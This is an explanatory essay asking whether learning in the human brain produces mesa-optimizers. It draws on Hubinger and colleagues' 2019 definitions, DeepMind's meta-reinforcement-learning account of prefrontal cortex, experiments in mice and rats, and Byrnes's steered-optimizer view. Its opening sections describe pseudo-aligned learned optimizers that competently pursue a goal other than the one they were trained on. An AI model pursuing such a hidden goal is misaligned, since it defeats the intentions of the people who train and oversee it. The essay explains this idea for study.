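# Whether human brains contain mesa-optimizers, and whether addiction, OCD and internal conflict are inner alignment failures

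## What a mesa-optimizer is, and three different claims about the brain

A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer that another optimizer produced by training or selection. The term comes from AI safety, where researchers worry that training a neural network by one standard may produce a network that does its own planning by a different one. Some people have asked whether something similar happens in humans. Brains learn throughout life, and reward steers much of that learning. This learning may build new goal-seeking processes inside the brain, and their goals may sometimes differ from the rewards that shaped them. If so, addiction, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), anorexia and ordinary inner conflict might be examples of what AI researchers call an inner alignment failure. The idea is hard to state precisely because people use the same words for several claims of very different strength.

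### The definitions of 2019

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues coined the term *mesa-optimizer* in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They define an *optimizer* as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective that the system itself represents. A bottle cap is good at keeping water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search. The optimizer was the human designer, who searched through possible caps for one that would keep the water in.

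Whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm inside it, and its behaviour is at best indirect evidence of that algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues call the goal an observer would infer from a system's behaviour its *behavioral objective*, and they note that even a brick arguably has one, which is to behave like a brick. The objective that matters is the one the system actually uses to rank its options. If a man acts as though he wants nothing but drink, it is still an open question whether any process in his brain searches for ways to get it.

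Training a neural network always involves at least one optimizer, the training algorithm, which searches through possible settings of the network's connection weights. Hubinger and colleagues call this the *base optimizer*, and the criterion by which it selects the *base objective*. The network that comes out is often just a mass of well-tuned rules. But it might also carry out a search of its own, say by predicting the results of several plans and picking the best. In that case there are two optimizers. The network is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the criterion by which it picks is its *mesa-objective*. ("Mesa" serves here as an opposite to "meta": a meta-optimizer stands above the base optimizer and a mesa-optimizer below it.) If the mesa-optimizer plans perfectly, the relation between the two objectives is

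$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big).$$

Here θ is the network's weights and π<sub>θ</sub> is its policy, meaning its whole pattern of behaviour with those weights. The left-hand formula scores the policy and does not contain O<sub>mesa</sub>. Training rewards good behaviour whatever objective produces it, so any mesa-objective that yields good behaviour during training will survive.

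The standard illustration is an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. The base objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door, but an objective that gave 1 for reaching anything red would have produced exactly the same behaviour in training. The agent is then put in mazes with blue doors and some red objects. If it heads for the doors, it is *robustly aligned*. If it uses the skills it learned in training to reach the red objects instead, it is *pseudo-aligned*. Hubinger and colleagues worry less about an agent that blunders into walls than about one that remains competent in the new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

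The *inner alignment problem* is how to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. The *outer alignment problem* is how to close the gap between the base objective and what the programmers wanted. If the programmers wanted the agent to leave the maze but training rewarded it for reaching doors, some of which open onto cupboards, then an agent that seeks doors has an outer alignment failure but no inner one, because it pursues the objective it was trained on.

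Why would training ever produce an optimizer, when fixed rules are cheaper to run? Hubinger and colleagues answer mainly from variety. Suppose that an environment contains N situations, each of which calls for its own policy, and that the base optimizer has a total budget P of optimization power. It can spend f(x) of the budget on building a network able to do an amount x of searching on the spot, and spread the remainder over the N situations as ready-made rules. Each situation then gets

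$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero while x stays the same, so searching on the spot becomes more and more useful. They also argue that a general method for solving mazes is shorter to write down than a list of every turn in one very long maze. Tic-tac-toe needs only a few rules, so there is little reason to expect a learned search there.

Hubinger and colleagues call the formula a toy model, but human life is about as varied as environments get, so the argument gives some reason to expect search in brains. It gives less reason to expect that *learning* put the search there. They observe that building in a search procedure by hand reduces the pressure on training to produce one. If evolution wired a planner into the brain before birth, experience is less likely to produce another. They also concede that "optimizer" has no general, precise definition,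 which makes it hard to tell whether a given network is one. Critics of the comparison with brains emphasize this problem.

Hubinger and colleagues stress that "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole learned algorithm, when that algorithm is a search, and not to a subsystem or "subagent" that has emerged within the network. When people say that part of them wants the cake and part of them does not, they are describing how a learned system divides into pieces. That may be a fair description of a mind, but the arguments from variety and brevity are not about such divisions.

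### Reward, value and two kinds of control

To apply these definitions to learning in a brain, we need a base objective, and the usual candidate is reward. The vocabulary for this comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn to choose actions that bring reward and avoid punishment. For example, a woman starts a new job and drives there every morning. In her first week she turns off the main road to try a bakery, and the pastry is excellent.

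*Reward* is the brain's innate evaluative response to the sugar and fat. It is distinct from the pleasure she feels and from any benefit the pastry might have for her chances of having descendants. In *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Dolan and Dayan (2013) list the quantities in a typical problem of this sort: states (she is at the junction), actions (turn, or drive on), transitions (turning leads to the bakery) and utilities, meaning the immediate worth of each state. Utilities depend on the learner's condition. For example, water is worth more to someone who is thirsty, and a pastry is worth more to someone who skipped breakfast. The learner has to find a policy, a choice of action for each state, that yields high utility in the long run.

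She has to choose at the junction, some minutes before the first bite brings the reward, so she needs to estimate the reward that turning will lead to. A *value function* is a learned set of such estimates.

Estimates improve through *reward prediction errors*. In the usual formulation, the error on moving from state s to state s′ is δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward received, V is the value function and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. On the first morning, the pastry is better than she expected, so δ is positive and the estimate goes up. After a month, she expects exactly what she gets, and δ is about zero. When the bakery is shut one day, δ is negative and the estimate goes down a little.

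Neuroscientists think short bursts and dips in the firing of midbrain dopamine neurons signal this quantity. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) summarizes the classic finding, which closely matches the bakery example. The neurons fire above baseline when a reward exceeds expectation, at baseline when the animal fully predicts the reward, and below baseline when an expected reward fails to come. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, rank the hypothesis among the most influential ideas in neuroscience, "although not without controversy".

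Calling reward *the* base objective of the brain's learning is a simplification, because dopamine seems to drive several kinds of learning. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) reports dopamine recordings from two regions of the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain, taken while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another. Dopamine tracked prediction errors even though no reward was at stake. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports dopamine signals that concern which action an animal takes and carry no information about value. These findings don't refute the reward account.

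In those first weeks the woman predicts that turning will take her to the bakery, where she can get a pastry, and she turns only if she wants one now. Psychologists call this *goal-directed*, or model-based, control, because it draws on an internal model of what leads to what. A year later she makes the turn while thinking about a meeting. This is *habitual*, or model-free, control, in which the junction sets off the turn whether or not she is hungry. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) also uses driving as its example, in which a beginner plans each manoeuvre and a practised driver changes gear without thinking about it.

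*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (2016) describes a model-free system as storing an average reward for each action in something like a look-up table, which takes little computation to consult but is slow to correct. A model-based system adjusts at once, but it has to work through a tree of possible consequences every time. If the woman hears on the radio that the bakery has burned down, her planning changes that morning, but her habit may take several wasted turns to fade. The two systems also depend on partly separate circuits. *Motivational control of habits* (2025) links planning to prefrontal cortex and the inner part of the upper striatum, and habit to a loop through sensorimotor cortex and the outer part.

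Under the 2019 definition, goal-directed control looks a good deal like an optimizer, because it searches through options and ranks them by a current objective. Habitual control looks more like the bottle cap, because past selection produced it but it doesn't search through options. A habit is therefore not an optimizer, so even a habit that ruins someone's life isn't a misaligned optimizer.

### Where the question came from

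The suggestion that human troubles might be inner alignment failures came up in a discussion on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI. It came after Adam Scholl (2020) posted *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, his notes on an interview with Botvinick, then director of neuroscience research at the AI company DeepMind. Botvinick's group had used reinforcement learning to train networks on series of related tasks, and found that the trained networks seemed to run a second learning algorithm. The group then proposed that the dopamine system trains prefrontal cortex in much the same way.

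In the comments, Scholl wrote that he suspected mesa-optimization is common in humans. He could imagine that many cases of addiction, OCD and "goodharting" come from something one might reasonably describe as inner alignment failure. (Goodharting means pursuing a measure at the expense of what it was supposed to measure, as when a student learns to pass the exam without learning the subject.) He also included everyday personal conflicts of the kind addressed by Internal Family Systems, a therapy that treats the mind as a family of parts. Anorexia seemed to him the most straightforward candidate. He was puzzled that such failures, if they are common, do not kill people more often.

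Scholl presented these as guesses. He said he was not confident in the claim, or that it was a "joint-carvey ontology", meaning a way of sorting things that follows real divisions in nature. The second doubt deserves more attention than it usually gets, because "inner alignment failure" could turn out to be a term like "weed". Weeds are not a group of related plants, so learning the biology of one tells a gardener little about the next. Similarly, "inner alignment failure" might fit addiction, OCD and internal conflict without explaining any of them.

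Another participant in the thread saw no reason for an inner alignment failure in the brain to look like dysfunction. On this view, one sign of such failures would be that people pursue a wider range of ultimate goals than genetics can explain. A lifelong passion for stamps would then be as good an example as compulsive hand-washing.

### Three claims that people run together

The thread also shows how easily people confuse different claims about mesa-optimizers. One commenter called humanity "a walking catastrophic inner alignment failure", arguing that natural selection optimized people for genetic fitness, which hardly anyone can even define. Another gave drugs and pornography as examples of the mind finding a hack to get more dopamine. The reply was that this describes humans as mesa-optimizers produced by natural selection, whereas Scholl's post concerned something "one level deeper".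 Three claims need to be kept apart, each with its own base optimizer and base objective.

| Claim | Base optimizer | Base objective | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution produced brains that optimize | Natural selection | Inclusive genetic fitness: the spread of an organism's genes through its own offspring and its relatives' | The whole brain, with its innate rewards and learning rules |
| Learning within a life produces a new optimizer in the brain | The brain's reward-driven learning | Reward over time | One learned process that searches by an objective of its own |
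| Learning within a life produces several optimizers with rival goals | The same learning, working on separate parts of the brain or in separate situations | Reward over time, as it came in the situations that shaped each part | Several learned processes that compete for control of behaviour |

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as their example. They say plants only carry out heuristics that selection has picked for them, while humans plan and can therefore do things that are entirely new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers. Humans also place little value on how common their genes are. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still uses the example, citing contraception and a taste for sweet food that once led people to scarce nutrition and now makes them overweight. Hubinger and colleagues explain why selection would favor such proxies. A child who cared only about spreading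 its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, which is far more complicated than having toes that hurt.

Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not expect the evolution analogy to survive intense scrutiny. One difference is that selection works on populations and DNA, while training works directly on the weights of one neural network. But the core claim, that brains plan for goals other than spreading genes, is not seriously in doubt. Even *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, which argues against using evolution to predict how people will build AI, treats natural selection as the outer algorithm and the brain's algorithm as the inner one.

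This implies nothing about learning within a lifetime, because a brain could be a mesa-optimizer relative to evolution even if all its planning machinery were innate. The same behaviour can also be classified differently depending on the level. When someone with a sweet tooth overeats, that is an inner alignment failure relative to evolution, because selection favoured fitness and the brain pursues sugar. It isn't one relative to learning within that person's life, because sugar is rewarding and the person has learned to seek what was rewarded. At this level the gap is between reward and fitness, which makes it an *outer* alignment failure. The same is true of the drug user in the thread, at least insofar as the drug simply delivers reward.

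The dispute is therefore about learning within a lifetime. To show that this learning produces an optimizer in the strict sense that Hubinger and colleagues defined in 2019, one would need to show that experience built the search itself, and did not merely teach an innate planner what to value. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that the planner is innate and that reward continually steers it. He still describes inner alignment failures in the brain, but he means mismatches between a person's learned values and the innate reward that shaped them. This sense is looser, so a case can count as a failure in Byrnes's sense but not in Hubinger's.

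The claim that there are several such optimizers needs still more evidence. The warning about subagents applies here, because evidence that the learned part of a brain performs a search is not evidence that it contains two searches with opposed aims. Someone who makes the claim has to find the boundaries between the parts and show that each part ranks options by its own goal. The experience of conflict is not enough to show this. Suppose the woman on her way to work has eaten a large breakfast and decided against a pastry, but still finds herself turning towards the bakery. Her conflict is real, but only her planning involves search, because the turn is a habit.

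## The view that prefrontal cortex is a learned learning algorithm

The most developed argument that a brain acquires a mesa-optimizer during its lifetime is a theory about prefrontal cortex. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and their colleagues at DeepMind set it out in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), the work that Botvinick described in the interview behind Scholl's post. They propose that dopamine slowly trains prefrontal cortex until its neural activity amounts to a second reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns faster than the dopamine-driven one and suits the tasks the animal meets. They call this arrangement *meta-reinforcement learning*.

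The theory began as an attempt to explain why the brain seems to have two reinforcement learners. On the standard account, dopamine's prediction errors adjust synapses in the striatum so that rewarded actions become more likely. But neurons in prefrontal cortex also track recent choices and rewards and use them to estimate each option's value, which is most of what a reinforcement learner does. Dopamine signals also sometimes reflect knowledge of how a task works, which a simple learner of the standard kind shouldn't have. Both facts make sense if the dopamine-driven learner builds the prefrontal one and then draws on its predictions.

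### How a network learns after its weights are frozen

Wang and Kurth-Nelson support the theory with simulations of a recurrent neural network. The units of such a network feed back into one another, so its activity at one moment depends on its activity the moment before. At each step t, the network receives an observation o<sub>t</sub>, its own last action a<sub>t−1</sub> and the reward r<sub>t−1</sub> that followed. It combines these with its previous activity h<sub>t−1</sub> and picks an action:

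$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1},\, o_t,\, a_{t-1},\, r_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t).$$

A separate and much slower process changes the weights θ:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \delta_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t).$$

Here δ<sub>t</sub> is a reward prediction error, η is a small learning rate, and the last term is the direction to move the weights to make the action just taken more likely. The network becomes a little more likely to repeat an action in the same circumstances if it turned out better than expected, and a little less likely if it turned out worse. The full rule has further terms that train the network's value estimates and keep it trying a variety of actions. On this theory, dopamine carries δ in the brain, and the network is prefrontal cortex together with the parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus that connect to it.

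The simplest demonstration uses a *two-armed bandit*, which is a choice between two slot machines with different and unknown odds. The network trains on a long series of episodes, each with many pulls on a new pair of machines with new odds. The experimenters then freeze the weights, which amounts to setting η to zero, and give the network a pair it hasn't played. Suppose the left machine pays 25% of the time and the right one 75%. The network tries both and gradually settles on the right. If the odds are closer, such as 60% and 40%, it takes longer to settle, as it should. It does about as well as standard algorithms designed specifically for bandits.

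The second equation is switched off during this test, so the weights can't be storing what the network learns about the new machines. That information must be in the activity h, which the first equation keeps updating. The slow process has therefore produced a network that can learn while its weights stay fixed.

The inner learner can also differ from the process that built it. In one version, the two machines' odds always added up to 1, so a failure on the left was also a reason to try the right. Networks trained on these pairs found the better machine sooner than networks trained on unrelated odds. Although the weight-changing rule does not contain this regularity, the network learned it from the series of problems, and its fast learning then relied on it.

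Wang and Kurth-Nelson claim that this effect arises whenever a reward-driven rule trains the weights of a recurrent network on a series of related tasks. Humans plausibly meet these conditions.

### The two-step task

Finding the better of two slot machines doesn't require planning. Neuroscientists designed the *two-step task* to distinguish planning from habit. In the version Wang and Kurth-Nelson used, the player first chooses action A1 or A2. A1 leads to state S1 80% of the time and state S2 20% of the time, and A2 does the reverse. One state pays out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and each trial has a 2.5% chance of randomly reassigning these payout rates.

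Suppose that the player chooses A1, ends up in S2 by the rare route, and gets a reward. A habit learner credits the action that came before the reward, so it becomes more likely to choose A1 again. A planner credits S2, and A2 is the better way to get there. If S2 is now the state that pays 90% of the time, the two actions are worth

$$A2:\ 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74, \qquad A1:\ 0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.26.$$

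The planner therefore switches to A2. When a rare transition goes unrewarded, the habit learner switches away from A1, but the planner stays with it because A1 usually leads to the other state.

Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained eight copies of their network on this task, each for 10,000 episodes of 100 trials, and tested them with the weights frozen. The networks behaved like planners. In one network they examined in more detail, the reward prediction errors also closely matched those of a planning algorithm (r² = 0.89). These errors were essentially unrelated to the part of a habit learner's errors that doesn't overlap with a planner's.

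This result matters most for the question about mesa-optimizers because a model-free rule trained the weights, yet produced a network that behaves as though it plans. Wang and Kurth-Nelson suggest that planning in prefrontal cortex may arise in the same way. If so, experience would have built the planner, as the strict claim about learning within a lifetime requires. But the match with people is imperfect, because the network behaved purely like a planner, unlike the people in an earlier study of the task.

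### Simulations of monkeys and people

Wang and Kurth-Nelson then compared the same kind of network with several findings from animals and people. In one experiment, monkeys chose between two targets by looking at them, and sometimes got juice. In the simulated version, a target's chance of paying grew while the player neglected it:

$$p_n = 1 - (1 - p_0)^{n+1},$$

where p<sub>0</sub> is the target's base rate and n is the number of trials since the player last chose it. If the base rate is 0.2, the chance is 0.2 at n = 0 and 0.59 at n = 3. A good strategy here is to visit each target in proportion to what it yields, and the monkeys did so. After about 15,000 episodes of training, the network did too, even with base rates that the experimenters had left out of its training. Its units also carried the variables that neuroscientists had found in the monkeys' prefrontal neurons, such as the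 last choice, the last reward and the current value of the options.

Another simulation tested how much a surprising result changes an estimate. If a machine's odds are steady, one surprising result should count for little, but if the odds keep shifting, recent results should count for more. People adjust in this way, and the network did the same with its weights frozen. About 37% of its units tracked how volatile the odds were. The network's effective learning rate in these tests was orders of magnitude higher than 0.00005, the rate at which training had changed its weights. This is good evidence that the fast learner isn't just the slow one described differently.

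A third simulation addressed the puzzle about dopamine. Monkeys saw one of two targets on each trial. Only one target was rewarded at any given time, and occasionally the two swapped roles. As soon as a monkey discovered that one target had changed, its dopamine neurons also responded differently to the other, before the monkey had any new experience with it. The network's prediction errors showed the same pattern. In the model, the expected reward comes from the recurrent network, which had learned that the targets change together, so the prediction errors reflect that relationship.

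The clearest example of learning to learn comes from an experiment that the psychologist Harry Harlow published in 1949. A monkey chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which covered food. The same object covered the food for six trials, though the two objects changed places at random, and then Harlow brought in a new pair. At first the monkeys learned each pair slowly, but after much practice they needed only one trial with a new pair to choose correctly from then on.

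Wang and Kurth-Nelson replaced the objects with pictures on a simulated screen. The networks gained 1 point for choosing the right picture and lost 1 point for choosing the wrong one. The successful networks guessed on the first trial with a new pair and were nearly perfect after that, even with pictures they had never seen. But only 14 of the 50 networks reached this level. The task also required them to process images and stay facing the screen, so the 36 failures are not all failures to learn how to learn. Still, they show that in practice, training a recurrent network with reward on a series of related tasks doesn't guarantee that it will learn how to learn.

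Wang and Kurth-Nelson looked for broad qualitative resemblances to the animals' data and did not tune the network to fit it closely. Their simulations show that reward-driven training can produce prefrontal-like learning, but it would take experiments on brains to find out whether brains learn this way.

### Tests in mice and rats

The nearest equivalent in an animal to freezing a simulated network's weights is to stop its synapses from changing while leaving its neurons able to fire. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) did this in mice in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*. The orbitofrontal cortex is the part of prefrontal cortex above the eyes. The mice licked a spout on the left or the right for water. One spout was more likely to be loaded, and the odds changed every 60 to 80 trials without warning. Over weeks of sessions, the mice got better at choosing whichever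 side had recently given more water.

Mice learn at two speeds in this task. Within a session, a mouse works out which side is currently better. Across sessions, it improves at working this out. If the theory is right, the slow improvement should depend on changes in synapses and the fast learning on the activity of neurons.

Hattori and colleagues gave orbitofrontal neurons a protein that, under blue light, inhibits an enzyme needed to strengthen synapses but leaves already strengthened synapses alone. In five mice, they switched the light on for three seconds after every choice for 30 sessions. These mice were slower than five control mice to start using their reward history. The researchers then used the light in alternate sessions on five other mice that were already experts. It made no detectable difference to how well the experts followed the changing odds, so this intervention spared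 their within-session learning.

Hattori and colleagues also silenced orbitofrontal activity in six expert mice before about 13% of choices. On those trials, the mice almost stopped using their reward history and fell back on a fixed preference for one side. They largely recovered by the next trial. The experts' fast learning therefore needed orbitofrontal activity, but apparently not the kind of synaptic change that had helped establish this ability.

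This is close to what the theory predicts, and it is much stronger evidence than a resemblance between a network and a monkey. It still leaves some room for other explanations, partly because the failure to find an effect in experts comes from only five mice. Hattori and colleagues also acknowledge that the protein doesn't block every kind of synaptic change, and that other brain regions help to store and update values. For example, synapses in the striatum could be doing some of the fast learning with information from orbitofrontal cortex. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (Miller, Botvinick and colleagues, 2022) argues that the region's value signals are used to learn and not to choose, which would be compatible with this division of labour.

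The mouse task also doesn't test for planning. A mouse can do well by favouring the side that has given more reward recently, without predicting any outcomes. Wang and Kurth-Nelson had predicted more specifically that disrupting brief dopamine signals early in training would stop planning from emerging in tasks like the two-step task. Hattori and colleagues blocked synaptic change in a different task, so they didn't directly test that prediction.

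A more recent preprint, *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (Sun, Comrie and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to it, because the animals had to learn a rule about how rewards change. The researchers trained four rats in a maze with three foraging patches, each containing two food ports. The longer a rat stayed in a patch, the less likely its ports were to give food, and the chance of food recovered once the rat went to another patch. With several days' experience, the rats more often left a patch right after a reward, whereas a learner that only averages recent results would stay. They also sometimes visited a poor patch once before returning to the good one.

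Sun and colleagues recorded from medial prefrontal cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and decoded how strongly its activity favoured leaving the current patch. On the first day under the new rule, a reward reduced this signal. By days five to seven, the signal rose even after a reward, as it should if the patch is about to run out. In three of the four rats, it also reset more strongly on entry to a new patch, before the rat found out whether there was food. The rats had changed how they learned from a reward, and their prefrontal activity had changed too. Sun and colleagues did not test whether changes in prefrontal synapses were responsible.

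These experiments show that experience alters a fast learner, but it is harder to show that experience built it, because evolution may have supplied most of it. Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, treats natural selection as the slow outer process, which improves an animal's starting state and learning rules over generations. An adult's fast prefrontal learner would look much the same whether evolution or experience built it. Blocking synaptic change during training helps to distinguish the two, but the treated mice in Hattori's experiment still learned, but late. Byrnes credits evolution more than experience because he thinks the planner itself is innate.

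### Shah's objection

In his 2020 post, Scholl called the theory a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that readers were treating "extremely basic RL theory" as important news.

The objection starts from *partial observability*, the reinforcement learning term for when an agent can't see everything that matters to its choice. The bandit is a simple example. Suppose one machine pays 75% of the time and the other 25%, and a coin toss decides which is which. The machines look the same in every episode, so a policy without memory can't respond to their odds and wins half the time on average, whatever it does. A policy that remembers past rewards can find the better machine and win almost 75% of the time over a long episode. Training for reward therefore favours policies that depend on the past, and a policy that uses past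 rewards well will look like a learning algorithm. Shah compared this to an agent that plays Pong and looks at where the ball is before moving.

Scholl replied that the researchers themselves had seemed surprised, and that almost all of them had published on machine learning before. But their surprise shows only that they hadn't expected the result. Shah didn't deny that the network learns. He thought it reasonable to say either that the network was conditioning on its observations or that training had produced a separate learning algorithm. He argued that "mesa-optimization" could mean two things here. It could mean that a trained policy adapts without further changes to its weights, in which case any intelligent system trained this way will do it and we learn nothing new from the finding. Or it could mean that the weights contain a search algorithm, and the finding is almost no evidence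 for that.

"Almost no evidence" is fair for the bandit and for Harlow's task. A network could handle Harlow's task with one short rule, which is to keep choosing a picture if it was rewarded and otherwise choose the other one. It would guess on the first trial and be perfect from the second, like a practised monkey, without ever comparing possible futures. Another commenter made the same point with a rule that usually picks whatever has brought the best rewards in the last ten steps and occasionally picks at random.

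Even the two-step task is weaker evidence than it looks, because a player could follow a short table of rules: stay after a reward that follows a common transition, switch after a reward that follows a rare one, and do the opposite when no reward comes. Wang and Kurth-Nelson looked at the effects of several past trials and ruled out one model-free explanation of this kind, but researchers dispute how well such tasks measure planning. Hubinger, whose definition of an optimizer depends on a network's internal structure, agreed with Shah that the finding was not evidence about that structure.

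One participant replied that such networks do something more sophisticated than play the winner, namely approximate Bayesian inference. Take a machine about which the player knows nothing at first, so that all odds are equally likely. After s wins and f losses, the best estimate of its chance of paying is

$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}.$$

One win in one pull and 27 wins in 40 pulls both give an estimate of 0.67. A Bayesian player would still treat the two machines differently, because the first estimate could easily be wrong and another pull of that machine would be informative. The win and loss counts are *sufficient statistics*, meaning that they contain everything in the history relevant to the choice. According to this reply, training shapes the network's activity until it tracks such statistics.

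The simulations give the reply some support, since a rule that repeats whatever was last rewarded wouldn't match purpose-built bandit algorithms or adjust its learning rate to the volatility of the odds. But the reply addresses whether the network is crude, and Shah's objection was about whether it searches. As the reply allowed, a system can keep excellent track of what is probably true and then act on it by a simple rule. Evidence of search would be a step inside the network that works out where A1 and A2 would lead and ranks them by the result. Wang and Kurth-Nelson report that activity tracks values and the current state of the task, which a planner would need but a simpler system could also use.

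### A second learner with the same goal

If further work found a search of this kind in prefrontal cortex and showed that experience had built it, prefrontal cortex would contain a mesa-optimizer in the strict sense. That would not yet show that addiction or OCD is an inner alignment failure, because the mesa-optimizer could be pursuing the same reward that trained it. In the bandit simulations, the slow process favours networks that find the better machine, and the fast learner does find it, so even if both are optimizers, they have the same goal.

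Such a learner could still fail. Suppose the network that trained on pairs of machines whose odds added up to 1 were given two machines that both pay 10% of the time. It would presumably treat each loss on one machine as a good sign about the other, and keep switching between them. But it would still be pursuing the same reward, with a mistaken belief about the machines. This resembles the maze agent that blunders into walls more than the one that skilfully seeks out red objects.

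For the goals to differ, the fast learner would have to treat something as reward other than the reward that trains the weights. The theory allows for this. Wang and Kurth-Nelson note that the network doesn't need to receive the reward itself as an input, because any signal that reliably accompanies reward would do, such as the taste of juice. Dopamine could also serve as that input, in addition to changing synapses.

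They tested the second possibility by simulating an experiment on rats, which chose between a lever that always gave a small reward and one that sometimes gave a large one. When experimenters blocked the rats' dopamine signal each time the risky lever gave a reward, the rats chose it less. In the simulation, Wang and Kurth-Nelson froze the network's weights and lowered the prediction error it received whenever the risky option gave a reward. The network then chose that option less, even though its rewards hadn't changed.

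Here the fast learner loses real reward by following its input signal, which looks like the start of an inner alignment failure but could also be the result of the false information the network was getting. If a driver runs out of petrol because her fuel gauge is broken, that doesn't show she cared more about the gauge reading "full" than about getting home. A clear case of misalignment would be a fast learner that had accurate information about both the signal and the reward and still chose the signal. Neither these simulations nor the experiments on mice and rats include such a case.

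## The view that cortex is steered by innate reward

Steven Byrnes rejected the premise of Scholl's post in the comments, writing that "mesa-optimizer" was not a good description of the brain except at the level of evolution. He preferred *steered optimizer*, by which he means a built-in learning and planning algorithm whose goals another system continually shapes by sending it reward. He compared the brain to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which searches through possible moves because its programmers wrote a search procedure, not because a general-purpose network discovered one during training. Byrnes thinks the genome likewise specifies the brain's learning and planning algorithm.

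Byrnes, a former physicist, has since developed this view in a series of posts on how to make brain-like AI safe. He explains what the view implies for alignment in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, which he last revised in January 2026.

In Wang and Kurth-Nelson's theory, slow learning produces a new learning algorithm in prefrontal cortex. Byrnes thinks newborns and adults run the same algorithm, and experience changes only its contents, which are what the person knows and values. On this view, the brain contains an optimizer, but learning within the person's lifetime didn't build it.

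Byrnes argues that the genome can specify a planner but not the planner's goals, because the concepts in those goals don't exist yet at birth. A genome can't contain the instruction "value the respect of your colleagues" if the brain has no concept of a colleague and nobody can predict which neurons will come to represent one. The planner therefore has to start learning first, and other parts of the brain have to steer it as it learns.

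### The two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems, based on whether they learn from scratch. The *learning subsystem* includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the brain. It produces little of use at birth and gradually builds a model of the world. The *steering subsystem* is mainly the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that regulates hunger, thirst and temperature. Its mostly innate circuits produce reward and other training signals, along with reflexes that an animal needs before it has learned anything.

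The steering subsystem also has some senses of its own. An essay in the magazine Asterisk about Byrnes's work gives the example of the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual system in the midbrain that detects motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene. But innate senses can't explain why a researcher feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist she admires, because no innate circuit can recognize such a person.

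Byrnes's solution is a set of circuits called *Thought Assessors*, which he places mainly in the striatum and nearby structures. Each one learns to predict a particular signal from the steering subsystem, such as the one that produces goosebumps or crying. It starts with inputs from many cortical neurons, keeps the connections that help it predict the signal, and weakens the rest. After enough experience, activity in the neurons for "admired scientist" can trigger an innate reaction, even though the circuit for that reaction has no representation of scientists. Byrnes thinks there are hundreds of these predictors. The most important one predicts *valence*, his word for how good or bad a thought is as a guide to action. In reinforcement learning, this predictor is called the value function.

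### One thought, from proposal to update

On the first morning that the woman notices the bakery on her way to work, her cortex generates a thought such as "I could turn off here and get a pastry", which includes both an action and its expected result. The value function estimates the thought's value based on similar thoughts in the past. Meanwhile, other Thought Assessors predict bodily reactions, such as salivation.

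These predictions reach the hypothalamus and brainstem. Innate circuits there may produce a response that overrides the value function's guess, but if they don't, the guess is used unchanged, which Byrnes calls *defer-to-predictor mode*. For example, if the woman is feeling sick, an innate response to the prospect of food might make the thought unattractive regardless of the guess. She keeps the thought in mind and acts on it if the resulting signal is positive, and drops it for another thought if the signal is negative.

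Then she bites into the pastry. Now the innate circuits have direct evidence from her tongue, so they override the guess with a strongly positive signal, and the value function moves towards it. Leaving out timing, we can write this as

$$v = \begin{cases} V & \text{if the innate circuits defer} \\ r & \text{if they override} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(v - V),$$

where V is the guess, r is the innate verdict, v is the signal that decides whether she keeps the thought, and α is a learning rate. When the innate circuits defer, v equals V and the guess doesn't change. Timing adds one more way to learn, because value also spreads backwards from later thoughts to the earlier ones that led to them.

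Byrnes uses this backward spread to explain habits. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), he describes someone who has walked to a shelf for candy so often that the thought of walking there has become attractive in itself, and who may find himself on the way without knowing why. Neuroscientists would usually call this behaviour model-free, but Byrnes dislikes the term. He thinks the habit is still a thought in the learned model of the world, but one that leaves out the consequences. His account makes the distinction between habit and planning less sharp, but it doesn't make a habit a separate optimizer, because the same machinery handles both.

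### Inner alignment as a match between value and reward

Byrnes borrowed the terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment" from Hubinger and colleagues, but notes that he uses them differently. In his sense, a brain-like system is inner-aligned if the value its learned value function assigns to a plan matches the reward that carrying out the plan would bring. It is outer-aligned if its innate rewards match what the designer intended. People have no designer, so applying this second definition to them requires treating evolution as the designer.

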